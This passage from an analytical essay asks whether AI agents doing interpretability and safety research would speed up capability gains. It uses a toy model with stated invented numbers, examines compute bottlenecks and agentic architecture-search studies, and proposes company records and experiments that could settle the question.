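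The 2023 debate about publishing would also matter less. If safety agents and capability agents work at the same company and share its internal records, engineers there can use a finding that was never published. The promise that Soares wanted from researchers would then have to apply between teams within one company. Secrecy still limits how far a finding spreads. Anthropic had METR leave out evidence that might help other developers, so a capability gain found at Anthropic may speed up only Anthropic, at least for a while.

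Finally, agents might make interpretability good enough to improve models' capabilities in ways it hasn't so far. Cammarata thinks that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt argues that weaker models can interpret larger ones. Labels for individual neurons don't show engineers what to change, but if agents could combine descriptions of millions of neurons into an account of what whole layers do, engineers might redesign those layers deliberately, as Bushnaq expected. This could be the largest effect, but it has the least evidence.

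Automation that produces many findings may also produce many false ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes, SAEs and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. If agents tested 5,000 false hypotheses at the usual 5% significance level, they would report about 250 false discoveries.

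### A model with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers helps show which of these arguments matter most. A human team makes 50 findings a year, and 10% of them suggest a change to the model. The company tests 10% of those changes, and 5% of the tests succeed. Agents make 5,000 findings a year and test half of the changes those findings suggest, unless the company has only 20 large training runs a year for testing.

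| | Human team | Agents | Agents with 20 large runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Suggested changes | 5 | 500 | 500 |
| Tests | 0.5 | 250 | 20 |
| Successes | 0.025 | 12.5 | 1 |

The agents have 500 times as many successes as the human team if they can test freely, but only 40 times as many if they are limited to 20 runs a year. The company would otherwise have used those runs to test other ideas. If 4% of those ideas would have succeeded, the company loses 0.8 successes a year to gain 1, which is a net gain of one success every five years.

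When runs are limited, doubling the number of findings to 10,000 adds nothing, because the agents already have more changes than the company can test. The result depends on whether ideas from interpretability are better than the ideas they replace. If half of the suggested changes came from false findings and never worked, the success rate would fall to 2.5%, and testing them would leave the company with 0.3 fewer successes a year. The company would presumably notice eventually and go back to its other ideas.

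Screening could make interpretability more valuable. Suppose that agents first try each change on a small model, and that 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones pass. About 17% of the interpretability ideas that pass would then succeed at full size, compared with 14% of other ideas that pass. The 20 runs would produce 3.5 successes instead of 2.9, a net gain of 0.6, which is three times the earlier figure. But most of the benefit of screening would come even without interpretability.

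People may still have to choose some of the next steps in research. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and had its models suggest a next step. A judge model rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen a good next step, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

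The limit on large runs also doesn't apply to some gains. Cache compression and steering change a finished model, so an agent can test them in hours on a few chips. For these, 12.5 successes may be a better estimate than 0.2, at least while easy savings remain. The main obstacle may be programming, since OpenAI's agents still fail most complex tasks involving inference code.

### More ideas than training runs

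Leading companies seem to have more ideas than they can test. Anthropic reports a sharp increase in new ideas, tools and initiatives from employees working with its models, far more than it can pursue. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink, although its researchers were each running a record number of experiments in August. Coding agents also need compute, and according to Udinmwen, top researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for them.

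*AutoResearch-RL (2026)*, which describes agents that edit a small model's training code to lower its loss, predicts that available compute will limit discovery more than researchers' time does. Its agents stop unpromising runs early, which makes the search up to 2.4 times as efficient. This kind of saving lets a company test more ideas with the same compute, whether or not those ideas come from interpretability research.

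OpenAI's experience in August supports the assumption that unused compute goes to other work. In the week after the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments, the GPU time allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A company that decided not to test ideas from interpretability would probably also use the compute for other experiments, so it would lose only the difference in value between these ideas and the next best ones.

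A fixed number of runs is a crude assumption, though. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a smoother model in which labour and compute for experiments are equally important:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, 100 times as much labour makes discovery 10 times as fast. Cotra uses this to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if the company's overall rate of progress has doubled. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to arrive perhaps 2–3 times as fast. Squaring this gives 4–9 times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because researchers who work faster use up the easy ideas sooner, and each further improvement takes more effort.

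In this model, if agents multiplied all research labour by 100, interpretability and direct capability research would speed up equally. Capability gains from interpretability would come ten times as fast, but their share of capability progress would stay the same. That share would grow if agents were unusually good at interpretability, or if interpretability needed less compute for each useful result. The second seems plausible, because reading the activations of a finished model takes far less compute than training a new one.

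### Searching for designs without understanding them

Agents may be able to improve models without studying how they work. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that there is probably a better way to do whatever someone wants to do with interpretability. The post is about safety, but the argument applies at least as well to efficiency, where agents can try many designs and keep the ones with the lowest loss.

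Xu and colleagues built the most fully documented system of this kind, ASI-ARCH. They started from DeltaNet, a linear attention design based on the delta rule. One agent proposes a change and writes the code, a second trains the model and fixes errors, and a third analyses the result for the next round. The designs that do well go on to larger tests:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Designs trained |
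|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 |
| 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 |
| 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 |

Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so each of the five largest runs used nearly 1,000 times as much compute as one of the smallest. Together, the five used more than twice as much as all 1,773 small runs. They were still modest by industry standards, since the longer of Qwen's two dense-model runs used about 300 times as much compute as each of the five.

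At 340 million parameters, 105 of the designs beat the existing ones. The best of the five finalists averaged 52.0% on 14 tests and the weakest 51.1%, compared with 51.4% for Mamba-2 and 51.0% for DeltaNet. These differences may be partly noise. Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed improvement on DeltaNet, predicted text better than the original but scored 0.6 points lower on average, mainly because of one test of yes/no questions. The improvement in perplexity, where lower is better, is more convincing, with one finalist reaching 15.8 on Wikipedia text, compared with 17.0 for DeltaNet and 16.7 for Mamba-2.

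However, the five finalist designs trained 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet, needed 42–99% more memory, and took nearly twice as long to process a prompt. All the models trained on the same amount of text, but in the time the finalists took, DeltaNet could have trained on 21–48% more. Measured by compute-equivalent gain, the improvement would be smaller than it appears from the test scores, and for some designs it might disappear.

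A language model sorted the system's ideas by source. It traced about half to a library that summarised roughly 100 papers on linear attention and 38% to the system's analysis of its own earlier experiments, and it classed 10% as new. Among the 105 successful designs, only 7% of the ideas were new. To analyse its experiments, the system compares scores and training curves from similar designs. It doesn't look at activations when choosing what to try next, so any influence from research on induction heads would have come through the papers.

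The successful designs mostly used gates and short convolutions, and one finalist has an output gate on each head, much like Qwen's. This suggests that an automated search could reach such a design without knowledge of attention sinks. But gates were already common in linear attention when the agents started, so this wasn't an independent rediscovery.

Other systems make progress by trying designs and measuring the results. *Language Modeling by Language Models (2025)* describes agents that read the literature, proposed designs and criticised each other's proposals. They produced 1,162 designs and tested the promising ones at sizes from 14 to 350 million parameters, with fewer runs at each larger size. The best designs did better than GPT-2 and Mamba-2 on six of nine benchmarks.

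In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search (2026)*, a language model's proposals improved a network quickly but then stopped helping. The researchers had the model divide its design into slots with interchangeable parts, and a conventional search algorithm found better combinations than the model had. This improvement came from searching more systematically and didn't require a deeper understanding of the network. Interpretability might also have helped when the model's proposals stopped helping, but we can't tell from this experiment.

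These searches are good evidence that agents can find modest improvements without interpretability, but weaker evidence about large ones. All of them used small models, and a search that relies on existing papers will mostly recombine known ideas. If a major improvement requires understanding something that trial and error keeps missing, these systems wouldn't find it, and their results wouldn't show that they had missed it.

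### Findings that agents could reuse

There doesn't seem to be a public case yet of a company making its models faster or more capable by using something that an agent working on safety discovered about a model's internals. This is only mild evidence that it hasn't happened, since companies have little reason to announce where such ideas came from. Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents did use a probe to train a more accurate model, but they had been asked to improve accuracy.

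The nearest published example of agents turning interpretability into performance is *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026). It had Claude Code and Codex invent statistical models for tabular data that predict well and that a language model can understand from a printed description. It tested understanding by asking GPT-4o questions such as what the model would predict for a certain input. One of the invented models predicted almost as well as TabPFN, the most accurate existing model in the comparison, and GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions about it correctly, compared with 17% for TabPFN.

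Singh and colleagues then gave the new models to four data-analysis agents, and the agents' scores on a test of complete analyses rose by 8–73%. A more interpretable tool directly made these agents more capable. But improving the agents was one of the aims, and the models are simple enough to print out, so the result is weak evidence about the side effects of studying a language model's activations.

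A finding from Goodfire shows what a reusable result might look like. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that the company removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Goodfire presented this as evidence that neurons are easy to interpret, but an engineer might see a way to skip most of the computation in the feed-forward blocks.

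The saving would probably be much smaller than 92%. The model has to compute an activation before anyone knows it is weak, so the engineer could skip only the calculations that come after it, unless something else predicted which activations to leave out. The 2.9% increase in loss is also larger than it sounds. For a model with a loss of 1.82, like Qwen's, it is about 0.05 nats, more than six times the improvement from the output gate in the longer run. An agent could check within days whether the saving is worth the higher loss, and most such checks would probably find that it isn't.

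### What safety would gain from more labour

Automation would give safety research more labour too. A company can limit side effects by giving its agents narrow questions, like those Lindsey's team now studies. This protection is incomplete because an investigation can turn up facts that nobody asked for, and other agents could later search thousands of the resulting reports for ways to save compute.

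Monitors and audits also work on models that already exist, so they don't have to compete for large training runs. In the invented example, a safety team could use far more than 20 of its agents' findings, but it may not have enough people to check them. Anthropic has already seen human code review become a bottleneck as agents write more code, and cites Amdahl's law, under which the slowest part of a process limits how much speeding up the other parts can help.

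If people do 20% of the work in a safety project, mostly checking, and agents do the other 80% a hundred times as fast, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208 of the original time, so it is 4.8 times as fast. An efficiency project that needs people for only 2% of the work, because a program can measure loss and speed, becomes 34 times as fast. These numbers are also invented, but safety research does seem to need more human checking. Capability research could therefore pull ahead of safety research even if interpretability had no side effects. Better ways to check safety findings might therefore improve the balance more than keeping interpretability results away from engineers.

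### Records that would decide the matter

AI companies could answer much of this from their own records. The most useful ones would show:

- where the idea came from for each change a company made to its architecture, training or inference code, and how much compute the change saved
- which other ideas the company tested or turned down, including ideas that failed in small models
- whether the people or agents who proposed a change had used interpretability results, and whether those results came from safety work
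- how much agent time and compute went to safety and to performance.

A company would do too few large runs to compare success rates reliably. To tell a 5% success rate from a 4% one with reasonable confidence, it would need about 6,700 tests of each kind. Even telling 20% from 4% would take about 60 of each, or 120 in total, which is six years of testing at 20 runs a year. Small tests are more informative because there are thousands of them, although some of their results won't hold at full size. The records would also need to show the size of each gain, as well as whether the test succeeded.

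A controlled experiment would be better still. A company could give two groups of agents the same papers, compute and goal, but let only one group examine activations and use interpretability tools. It could then train each group's best designs at a larger size. The whole ASI-ARCH search took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $40,000 at the price assumed earlier, so even a university could afford a small version. A second comparison could test whether capability agents benefit more from safety agents' findings than from an equal number of ordinary machine learning papers.

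OpenAI already does some of this reporting, publishing figures on agent use, how researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run and how its models score on a capability index. It also wants the law to require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. But the published figures measure how much research is happening and how quickly models improve, and don't show where successful ideas came from.

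Companies would probably refuse to publish a list of their best efficiency ideas, but outside evaluators could see one in private. METR read a private version of Anthropic's risk report along with other internal data, and had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on anything the company redacted. An evaluator with similar access could report how many of a year's efficiency gains began with interpretability research, and roughly how much compute they saved, without describing the ideas themselves.
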